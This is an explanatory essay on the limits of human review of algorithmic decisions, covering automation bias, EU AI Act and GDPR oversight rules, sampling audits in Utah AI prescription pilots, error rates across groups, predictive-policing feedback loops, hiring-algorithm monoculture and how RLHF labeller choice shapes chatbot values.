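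Stapleton (2025), in *Responsible Machine Learning in Child Welfare and Digital Mental Health*, reports that the workers' decisions had a smaller gap between Black and white children than the tool's recommendations alone would have produced. However, the tool alone was more accurate than the workers on the outcomes it had learned to predict. Those outcomes also differed from what the workers were trying to predict. If a worker sends an investigator because a child is in immediate danger, and the family gets help and stays together, a test based on later removals may count that decision as a mistake. Comparing the workers with the tool therefore requires first deciding what counts as a correct decision.

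### What weakens a review

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should have led a person to reject it. It produces errors of omission, as when a pilot overlooks a fault because no warning light came on, and errors of commission, as when a doctor orders an invasive test because the software wrongly recommended it. According to the research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it. Green adds that it persists after training, and even after explicit instructions to check the machine's output.

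Very short reviews leave no room for checking. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer program picked out claims in which the treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the refusals in batches.

Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the program was a simple tool for matching codes, not AI, that it helped to pay doctors faster, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. Reviewing claims after treatment may limit the harm of a refusal, but the patient can still end up with the bill. No one can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors' signatures did not make the program any more accurate, whether or not it was AI.

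Reviewers also need access to correct information that the system didn't use or got wrong. The Allegheny workers had the call and could look up the family's records, which showed the correct history even when the tool had read it as zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers hired later would do as well, since they might never learn to interpret the records without a score. The workers saw no explanation of the score. An explanation might have exposed the false zeros, but it might also have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records.

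Reviewers are also less likely to correct errors when overriding the system is difficult. If accepting a recommendation takes one click, but overriding it takes a written justification and a supervisor's signature, a busy reviewer will let doubtful cases through. Making overrides harder may be worthwhile where reviewers spoil more decisions than they fix, as in the example of 40 and 45. The organisation has to measure how many decisions reviewers spoil and how many they fix before it can choose how difficult to make overrides. It should also check whether the rule makes one kind of error harder to correct than the other.

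According to Green, having people make a preliminary decision before they see the machine's has helped in experiments. It gives the reviewer an independent view to compare with the recommendation. But the reviewer has to do the whole task by hand first, which removes much of the saving that led the organisation to buy the system.

### Who takes the blame

Many laws and official guidelines assume that human review works. Of the 41 policy documents on government algorithms that Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. Hardly any cite evidence that people can provide this oversight, and Green argues that most of the evidence shows they can't. In that case, requiring oversight may do harm by making a flawed system look safe enough to use.

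Green's example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can't improve sentencing if it must not change any sentence.

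Responsibility also moves to the person with the least control over the system. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man based on an incorrect face-recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers, who hadn't chosen the system, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. If officers reviewed 100 matches, kept all four correct ones and rejected 90 per cent of the false ones, about ten false matches would still get through. Even with such good review, about seven in ten of the people they pursued would be innocent.

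The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest operator takes the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the organisation that chose it. A reviewer can therefore serve the purpose of accountability without catching errors. Elish's argument doesn't excuse careless operators, but it means an inquiry should ask how much time, information and authority the operator had.

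Green's conclusion about the evidence seems too sweeping. As Green acknowledges, the Allegheny workers corrected some serious errors. People working with AI also usually do better than people alone, which matters wherever the law requires a person to decide. It is easier to accept Green's practical proposal that an agency should have to show evidence that human oversight works before relying on it to justify a system.

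### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The Act also requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely, such as by face, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for the police and border authorities. The second check helps much less if both people tend to accept the same wrong matches.

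These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were not ready. According to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, will apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, follow in 2028.

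Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for the share of errors that an overseer must catch. An article in The Parliament Magazine argues that the Act should require tests of human oversight. It reports an experiment in which people didn't learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after using it repeatedly and being told how it worked. This result casts doubt on whether designing a system for oversight will be enough. The delay before the oversight duties begin leaves time to run such tests.

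Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

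Green points out that the word "solely" could let an organisation avoid Article 22 by adding a token reviewer. Regulators have tried to prevent this with guidance, quoted by Green, that human involvement must be meaningful and that Article 22 still applies to a decision that someone has merely "rubber-stamped". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice also held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

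Some of the guidance treats very frequent agreement with the machine as a sign that the decision is effectively automated. But the agreement rate is a poor measure of review quality, because a reviewer could lower it by overturning decisions at random, and a reviewer checking a very accurate system would be right to accept nearly everything. Reviewers' results on cases with known answers would be much better evidence.

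The European Commission has proposed revising Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objects that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) noted that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and must still reach a deal with the European Parliament. The existing wording applies until a new law takes effect.

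## Finding harms that review of single cases misses

Tests with known answers measure how well a reviewer judges individual cases. A reviewer who does well on them can still miss harms that no single case shows. Some of these harms come from the number of cases, and others can be seen only by counting outcomes across a group of people, several months or several organisations.

### More cases than people can read

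In May 2026 OpenAI began to introduce Trusted Contact in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), an adult user can name another adult, such as a friend or relative, who must accept an invitation. If an automated monitor detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of specially trained people then reviews the situation. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message that gives the general reason and encourages them to check in, without including anything from the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish each review in under an hour.

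Human review is worthwhile here because a mistaken message could tell someone's mother about a crisis that never happened, but it takes time. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15 per cent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, so this is about 1.2 million people a week. Giving each of them one ten-minute review would take 200,000 hours a week, which is full-time work for 5,000 people.

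That figure assumes that every one of these people has signed up for Trusted Contact, which is optional, so the real load is smaller. It may be much smaller, because many users don't seem to know about the feature. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it, and that the feature didn't work in voice conversations. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers. If one in a hundred of the people at risk had signed up, 50 reviewers could do the work. Enrolment could be higher among people who expect a crisis. A psychologist told NPR that people in her focus groups, who had lived with suicidal thoughts, wanted a contact they could set up in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

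The calculation also leaves out false alarms, some of which OpenAI accepts in order to catch enough of these rare cases. If the monitor caught 90 per cent of the 1.2 million and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the other users, it would produce about 1.1 million correct alerts and 800,000 false ones. Reviewing them would take 7,800 people instead of 5,000.

If the team is too small, its decisions get worse or slower without any one decision looking wrong. Fifty reviewers can handle 12,000 alerts a week at ten minutes each. If alerts double, they must either spend five minutes on each or fall another 12,000 behind every week. A manager can detect this by tracking the number of alerts, how long each one waits and how long each review takes, and by comparing reviewers' results on known cases at busy and quiet hours. These figures don't cover people the monitor never flagged. As with Cerebral's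 messages, finding them takes a random sample of unflagged conversations, and here the sample would have to be very large. If 0.15 per cent of users were at risk and the monitor had caught none of them, someone would have to read the conversations of about 2,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one person at risk.

### Reviewing a sample

An organisation can also reduce the work by reviewing only some cases. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a US company, started a pilot in Utah in which an AI system issues first prescriptions for acne. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. The system can choose only from a list of approved topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne. The table combines the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* with the company's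 details in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it goes out | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A monthly sample of at least 10 per cent, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a physician | None given |

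To move up a stage, the system has to agree with physicians in at least 95 per cent of cases and cause no serious adverse events, and the state has to approve in writing. The company must report any severe event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to approving every prescription.

A random sample finds frequent mistakes more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the system writes 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten of them contain the same mistake. A random sample of 100 misses all ten about 35 per cent of the time. Over three such months, the chance of missing every mistake falls to about 4 per cent. But if only one prescription a month is wrong, the sample misses it nine times out of ten. Even when physicians find a mistake in the sample, most of the affected patients are outside the sample and already have their prescriptions, so the physicians then have to search the other records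 for the same mistake.

Even if 500 patients have no serious adverse events, as required, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 1,000 at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That uncertainty is probably acceptable for acne creams, because serious reactions are unlikely in the first place, but it would not be for a drug that can stop the heart. Utah's office likewise says it requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater.

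Public Citizen, a US consumer group, objects in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) to pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The May letter concerns the state's earlier pilots, in which AI renews existing prescriptions, but the objection applies equally to Nolla's third stage. The description is fair, but continuous review isn't always better. A physician who spends ten minutes on each of 100 sampled cases will probably learn more about the system than one who spends a minute on each of 1,000. However, sampling leaves the other 900 patients without individual protection, so it suits harms that are mild or easy to reverse.

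Who does the reviewing also matters. In Utah's first prescription renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, the AI generally agreed with physicians over five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the company's own physicians supplied the data. The state has since started an independent review.

Utah also changed how it counts Doctronic's cases. The whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but now each group of medications has to reach 250 separately. Under the old rule, 240 routine blood-pressure renewals and ten for a trickier drug would have been enough, and a good overall score would have been almost no evidence of how well the system handled those ten. An overall score can be just as uninformative about a small group of people.

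### Error rates that differ between groups

Suppose a system flags defendants who are likely to miss a court date. Its sensitivity and precision are both 60 per cent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share who would miss the date, which is 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would miss the date | 500 | 200 |
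| Flagged, and would miss it | 300 | 120 |
| Would appear | 500 | 800 |
| Flagged, but would appear | 200 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 10% |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of people the system flags among those who would appear in court. It is four times as high in group A as in the other group. A judge who reviews flagged defendants cannot notice this, because four in ten flags are wrong in both groups. The rates differ because the groups contain different numbers of people who would appear in court, most of whom the system does not flag.

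The gap follows from arithmetic. Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the sensitivity and *p* the precision. The system correctly flags a share *bs* of the group. If a share *p* of all flags is correct, the wrong flags make up *bs*(1 − *p*)/*p* of the group. Dividing by the share who would appear, 1 − *b*, gives

false-positive rate = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

With *s* and *p* both at 0.6, the last two factors multiply to 0.4. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so the false-positive rates are 40 and 10 per cent. A system with equal sensitivity and equal precision across groups therefore can't have equal false-positive rates when base rates differ, unless it makes no false alarms or catches nobody. A developer could lower group A's rate to 10 per cent by cutting its wrong flags from 200 to 50. If sensitivity stayed at 60 per cent, precision in group A would rise from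 60 to 86 per cent, so a flag there would be more likely to be correct than one in group B.

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017, after a dispute over COMPAS, the commercial risk score in the *Loomis* case. ProPublica had reported in 2016 that among defendants in a Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that the score's precision was about the same for both groups. Both sides were broadly right about the numbers, but they disagreed about which measure should be equal across the groups, which is a choice about values and can't be settled with statistics.

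The check is to calculate each error rate separately for each group, including the people the system did not flag. The results depend on which cases go into the totals. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games. For each position, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommends some applicants, and employers typically reject the rest.

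Under the "four-fifths" rule in US guidelines, a hiring process deserves scrutiny if one group's selection rate is less than 80 per cent of the highest group's rate and the gap is too large to be chance. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90, so it passed. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately, as the guidelines intend for a single employer. About 11 per cent of the positions failed the rule for Black applicants, and those positions received 26 per cent of all applications from Black people. Totals can hide such gaps completely. The paper gives the example of a system that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, which could still select men and women at the same overall rate.

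When researchers test hundreds of positions, some will fail by chance. Correcting for the number of tests lowered the share of positions that failed for Black applicants from 17.6 to 10.6 per cent. The corrected figure is still more likely to be too low than too high, because only about 40 per cent of applicants had reported their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had done so.

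### Predictions that shape later data

A system's predictions can also affect the data later used to train or test it. The best-known example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to patrol. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but by chance the records show 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol finds one offence a day wherever it goes.

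If patrols follow the recorded shares, six go to the first district and four to the second. They find six offences in the first and four in the second, so the recorded shares stay at 60% and 40% and seem to confirm the prediction. If all ten patrols instead go to the district with the most recorded crime, the first district gains ten recorded offences a day and the second gains none. After 30 days the records show 360 offences to 40, and the first district appears to have nine times as much crime. A supervisor who checked each arrest would find nothing wrong with it, because every recorded offence happened.

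In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed how this could happen by applying a published algorithm from PredPol, a leading vendor, to police records of drug offences in Oakland, California. The algorithm would have sent officers mainly to poorer districts with many Black and Hispanic residents, although estimates from a health survey suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. When they simulated 20 per cent more recorded offences in the places officers visited, the algorithm concentrated on those places even more. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), by Danielle Ensign and colleagues, showed mathematically that if the software learns only from offences that patrols discover, a small difference in crime between two districts can eventually send nearly all patrols to one of them.

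PredPol's defenders objected that it did not use drug offences. It relied on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not an officer is nearby. This weakens the feedback loop considerably. Some bias remains because victims in some districts are less likely to call the police, which alone can misdirect patrols.

The most direct evidence on the other side comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Jeffrey Brantingham, a co-founder of PredPol, and two colleagues analysed in 2018. They found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when the algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. The trial is stronger evidence of what happened in practice than a simulation is. But the analysts also worked from past crime records, so the result shows that the algorithm was no worse than the existing method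 in this respect, and both could have been caught in the same feedback loop.

Police can check the records against data that the predictions did not influence. They can separate offences that residents report from those that patrols discover, and use victim surveys. They can also count offences per patrol. In the example, six patrols find six offences in one district and four find four in the other, so both districts have a rate of one per patrol and the false difference disappears. This correction fails when the second district gets no patrols. Some patrols therefore have to go to places chosen at random, just as active learning needs labels for some randomly chosen examples.

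A similar loop can develop in hiring. If an employer hires mostly people whom a pymetrics model recommends, those people become the "current employees" on whom the next model trains. Applicants whom the first model wrongly rejected can't appear among the good examples, so the next model's training data contain no evidence of the mistake. Bommasani and colleagues did not test for this, but an employer could do so by interviewing a small random share of the applicants the model rejects.

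### When many employers use the same model

Rejected applicants can usually apply elsewhere, which limits the harm from one employer's mistake. Applying elsewhere helps less when the next employer uses the same system. Researchers call this sharing of systems *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that all grow one crop.

If 1,000 well-qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer independently wrongly rejects 20 per cent of them, there are 1,000 wrongful rejections, but the chance that all five reject any given person is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If all five employers instead adopt one shared model that wrongly rejects only 10 per cent, wrongful rejections fall to 500 and each employer is better off. But the same 100 people receive all of those rejections and get no interview anywhere. A reviewer at one employer sees only one rejection per person, and fewer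 mistakes than before.

A shared hiring algorithm can also hurt employers as a group. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than what any of them used alone. An employer whose first choice takes another job has to choose the next candidate from the same ranking as everyone else, with the same errors, and loses the benefit of an independent assessment.

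Later studies found that systems do share errors. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested models on standard fairness datasets and found that sharing training data reliably made bad outcomes fall on the same people. The effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that compares only groups could miss much of it. Results were mixed for models adapted from one large general model, and depended on the method of adaptation. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found the same pattern in systems already in use, and improving the models mostly did not reduce it. Cases that people also find difficult explained only part of the overlap in errors.

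Bommasani and colleagues provide the first large-scale measurement in hiring. Among people who applied to four positions, pymetrics' models rejected 10 per cent from all four. Among those who applied to ten, they rejected 4 per cent from all ten. The average rejection rate was about 42 per cent per application, so ten independent decisions at that rate would reject fewer than one applicant in 5,000 from all ten. Total rejection was still more common than chance, for every number of applications, when the researchers accounted for each position's own rejection rate.

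One reason is that 42 of the models served positions at more than one company, so someone who applied to two companies sharing a model could get the same score from both. More often, the models differed but used the same evidence. Applicants could play the games only once every 330 days, and pymetrics reused the results for later applications. If someone played badly because of a headache or a poor internet connection, that result could affect all their applications through pymetrics for most of a year.

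Some of the extra rejections would probably have happened anyway, because real applicants differ in ability and independent employers tend to turn down the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, where total rejection was about as common as independent decisions would produce. But the invented applicants were about equally appealing by design, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from that of real differences between applicants.

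In a simulation from the same study, the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants on all 495 models that it could still run. At least 52 models recommended each applicant, so by the models' standards nobody was unsuitable for every position. But suitable positions could be hard to find. To bring the chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1 per cent, an applicant had to try 25 positions related to those they had chosen, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Even then, a recommendation only means that a person will look at the application.

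*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) questions whether monoculture raises the risk of systemic exclusion, and argues that it can either increase or reduce people's control over their own prospects. For example, a single known standard can be easier to work towards, but also easier to game. Employers may also have reasons to choose differently from one another. In the model in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), firms that all interview the same top scorers lose out by competing for the same few people, so a firm may gain by looking further down the list. The pymetrics data show that total rejection was more common than chance would predict under one vendor, but not how often the same people would have failed with several vendors, especially if those vendors had trained their models on similar data.

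No employer can check for shared errors using only its own records. Someone has to link each applicant's results across employers and count the applicants all of them rejected. The vendor can do this, and so can a regulator or researcher who gets the data from the vendor.

### What audits and monitoring need

Defenders of human oversight can reasonably reply that these harms call for better audits and monitoring alongside the reviewers, since counting uncovered most of the harms described here. But such audits and monitoring depend on data and powers that many auditors don't have.

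A legal duty to audit can fall short, as it has in New York City. The city's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, but Bommasani and colleagues cite research that found it had limited effect because employers have some discretion over whether it applies to them. The city's guidance also lets a vendor pool data from several employers for an audit. Pooling pymetrics' data this way would have hidden the gaps in individual positions.

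Auditors need to know people's race, sex or other group, which organisations often avoid recording to protect privacy or prevent discrimination. Removing this information doesn't remove the bias. The pymetrics models scored games that contain no explicit demographic information, and the company tried to remove bias from each model, yet the gaps remained. An organisation can collect the information separately and share it with auditors but not with the people making decisions.

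To count errors, auditors also need to know what happened afterwards, including to the people the system rejected. Bommasani and colleagues could compare recommendation rates but did not measure whether the games predict good work, so they can't say which rejections were mistakes. A lender can estimate how often its rejections are mistakes by approving a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse. Some won't repay, and those losses are part of the cost of the audit.

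Access to data depends largely on the organisation being examined. Pymetrics agreed to share its data and gave up any right to edit or veto the research, but other vendors have no obligation to do the same. Utah wrote access into its contract with Nolla Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). State officials and approved outside auditors can get data for evaluation, with identifying details removed from individual records shared for outside validation. Removing these details protects patients but makes it harder to follow one person across several services, unless the services all replace that person's name with the same code.

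Even with good data, auditors may need years to get a clear result for a small group. Suppose a model recommends 58 per cent of white applicants for a position and 46.6 per cent of Black applicants, which is roughly at the four-fifths line. With 30 Black applicants and a very large number of white applicants, a standard test would detect the gap only about a quarter of the time. To detect it 80 per cent of the time with equal numbers in each group, auditors need about 300 people from each. If ten Black people apply each month, that takes two and a half years. Combining similar positions gives a faster answer, but combining too many can hide the gap again.

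Someone also has to act on the result. Under Utah's agreement with Nolla, a severe adverse event pauses the system within a day of being discovered. A gap in error rates between groups builds up gradually, without any such event. Monitoring can stop it only if the people in charge have decided beforehand which error rate to compare, how large a difference they will tolerate and after how many cases they will suspend the system.

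## Deciding what a system should aim for when people disagree

People whose interests conflict will disagree about how large a gap between groups to tolerate and what to give up to close it. In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan asks who is entitled to settle such questions.

### Rahwan's argument

The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person who supervises a system makes sure that it serves goals which the people it affects already share.
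2. A system with far-reaching effects also trades one value against another, such as security against privacy, and gives some groups benefits at other groups' expense.
3. The supervisor has no standing to settle those trades on everyone's behalf.
4. A far-reaching system therefore needs a *social contract* as well as a supervisor. The people it affects have to agree on its goals and on who bears which costs.

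An autopilot needs only a human supervisor, because everyone aboard has the same goal. But if one algorithm drives millions of cars, someone must decide how much risk pedestrians should bear to protect passengers. An expert driver's ability to tell when a car is about to crash doesn't help with that decision. Rahwan thinks the relationship between such an algorithm and the public is more like that between a government and its citizens than that between a drone and its operator.

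Rahwan leaves the claim about standing mostly implicit, but defends something close to it in a reply to the journalist Walter Lippmann. Lippmann argued in the 1920s that the public can't reason about policy and should only act as a check on those in power. Rahwan agrees that nobody can be well informed about every question, but denies that experts alone can dictate a society's values. A doctor can tell people that exercise improves their health, but how much health should count against other things they care about isn't a medical question.

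The idea of a social contract comes from political philosophy. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that a ruler's power is legitimate because it lets strangers make agreements and rely on them. Later philosophers added that the ruler must carry out the people's will and answer for violating their rights. This contract is figurative, and so is the one Rahwan proposes for algorithms. It would consist of lasting ways to set a system's goals and check that it keeps to them. These would work at the pace of public feedback on laws, much more slowly than an operator who corrects single decisions.

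### Passengers and pedestrians

Economists call a cost that falls on people who had no part in a decision a *negative externality*. Passengers buy self-driving cars or pay to ride in them, so a manufacturer has a commercial reason to put their safety first, and pedestrians may bear the extra risk. Suppose a manufacturer with a million cars on the road can choose between three settings, with these invented results:

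| Setting | Passengers killed per year | Pedestrians killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours passengers | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Intermediate | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Favours pedestrians | 30 | 10 | 40 |

A buyer who cares only about the people in the car will prefer the top row, although it kills 15 more people a year than the intermediate setting. Someone who counts every death equally will prefer the intermediate setting. Someone who thinks that passengers should bear most of the danger, because they chose to travel by car, may prefer the bottom row. More data would make the figures more accurate but wouldn't settle this disagreement. A safety driver wouldn't notice the difference between the settings, since even on the worst one only one car in 20,000 is involved in a death each year (if each crash kills one person).

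Regulators already make choices of this kind. A speed limit of zero would prevent every crash, but nobody could drive, so regulators look for a balance that the public will accept and adjust it with experience. Rahwan expects trade-offs in software to be harder to find, let alone negotiate, because a car's software contains many design choices rather than a single number, and because a system that learns may drift away from the balance its programmers intended.

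Even people who agree that a system should be fair may have to negotiate over which rule it follows, because fair rules can conflict. Rahwan describes a proposal by Leben, based on John Rawls's philosophy, to program cars to do what people would choose if they didn't know whether they would be the passenger or the pedestrian. Leben thinks they would make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible, a rule known as *maximin*. Suppose a car can stay on course and certainly kill one pedestrian, or swerve and give each of its three passengers a 40 per cent chance of dying. Swerving kills 1.2 people on average, so a rule that minimises deaths keeps the car on course. Under maximin the car swerves, because a 40 per cent risk of death is better than certain death. Both rules are impartial between passengers and pedestrians, so somebody has to choose between them on other grounds.

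### How preference labels shape a chatbot

Disagreements about values can enter a system long before anyone supervises it. Developers train chatbots partly on *preference labels*, each recording a labeller's judgement of which of two replies is better. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers use these labels to train a second model, called a reward model, to score replies. They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score well. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot on the labels directly.

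In the usual formula, the probability that a labeller prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference between their scores, *r*:

*P*(A preferred) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Suppose 60 per cent of labellers prefer a blunt answer to some kind of question and 40 per cent prefer a gentle one. The formula fits these labels if the blunt answer scores about 0.41 higher. A chatbot that always gives the highest-scoring answer will then be blunt every time, even though the labellers were divided. If its users differ from the labellers and mostly prefer gentle answers, it will disappoint most of them. In practice, training usually limits how far the chatbot moves from its starting point, which softens the effect.

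Who the labellers are therefore matters a good deal. According to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026), labellers are typically a convenience sample (people who were easy to recruit), and such samples over-represent some groups.

Whether an unrepresentative sample is a fault depends on the labellers' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes three roles. Labellers may *extend* the designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to judge themselves. They may provide *evidence* about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have *authority*, in which case their choice counts because of whom they represent, much as a legislature's does.

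OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was open about using labellers to extend its researchers' judgement. Coyne quotes its statement that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". The researchers screened applicants partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cut-off at 75 per cent. Labellers don't need to resemble the public for that purpose, but they do if the aim is to learn what the public finds offensive. Removing those who disagree with the designers would then defeat the aim. High agreement between labellers would also be the wrong test of quality, because labels should differ where the public disagrees.

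Coyne finds it implausible that a lone labeller has any authority over what a system does. A group might have some authority if it were a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agreed to be bound by its choices. This supports Rahwan's claim about standing, since the usual operator or reviewer meets neither condition.

Labellers often can't tell which role they have. The InstructGPT instructions asked them to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. One labeller might apply what they take to be company policy and another their own conscience, which Coyne suggests may partly explain why agreement in such projects is often low. A simple improvement is to ask separate questions. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), a dataset of judgements about AI-generated images, asked people how harmful they found each image and how harmful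 they thought other people would find it.

### How much labellers' backgrounds matter

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured how judgements vary between groups and then trained models on each group's judgements. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot replies to prompts about gender, using five-point scales for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The replies came from a model without safety filtering, so many were likely to be contentious.

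Men rated the replies 18 per cent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 per cent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44 per cent more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings and probably describe odds, which makes the differences smaller than they sound. For example, if a woman has a 50 per cent chance of rating a reply above a certain level of toxicity, 18 per cent lower odds would give a comparable man about a 45 per cent chance.

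People in the same group also disagreed a great deal. On toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among both women and men, and for the other groups it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. A balanced pool of labellers corrects for average differences between groups, but a few labellers from each group can't represent everyone in it, because one woman's ratings, for example, are a poor guide to another's.

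Ali and colleagues then trained seven models on the ratings. Training on women's ratings produced replies that scored about 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than training on men's. Scores for emotional awareness were about 5 points higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and about 5 points higher after training on white participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The differences are small but consistent, so the choice of labellers affects how a model behaves.

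The paper describes the higher scores as improvements, but they don't show which group's labels are better. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, did the scoring and agreed with human experts 85 per cent of the time. But the participants had disagreed about what counts as emotionally aware. If the scoring model and the experts judge emotional awareness as the liberals did, models trained on liberals' ratings will score higher.

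The method of combining ratings had a larger effect than the raters' sex. Training on every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained model, while training on the majority's rating reduced it by 0.158. The 0.084 difference is more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings, so an engineer who chooses majority voting for convenience may be making a more important decision about values than one who chooses between women's and men's ratings.

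Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information and that inclusive methods also improve safety. Their results only partly support the first point. Averaging the ratings, like majority voting, leaves one number per reply, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229, almost as much as keeping every rating. Majority voting may lose information about how strongly a minority objects. If three people rate a reply's toxicity as 2, 2 and 5, the majority rating is 2 and the average is 3.

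### Whose opinions models reflect

Other researchers compare finished models with surveys of the public. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested reward models on controversial topics and found that the models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and sometimes gave high scores to harmful stereotypes. These flaws matter because a reward model's preferences carry over to every chatbot trained with it.

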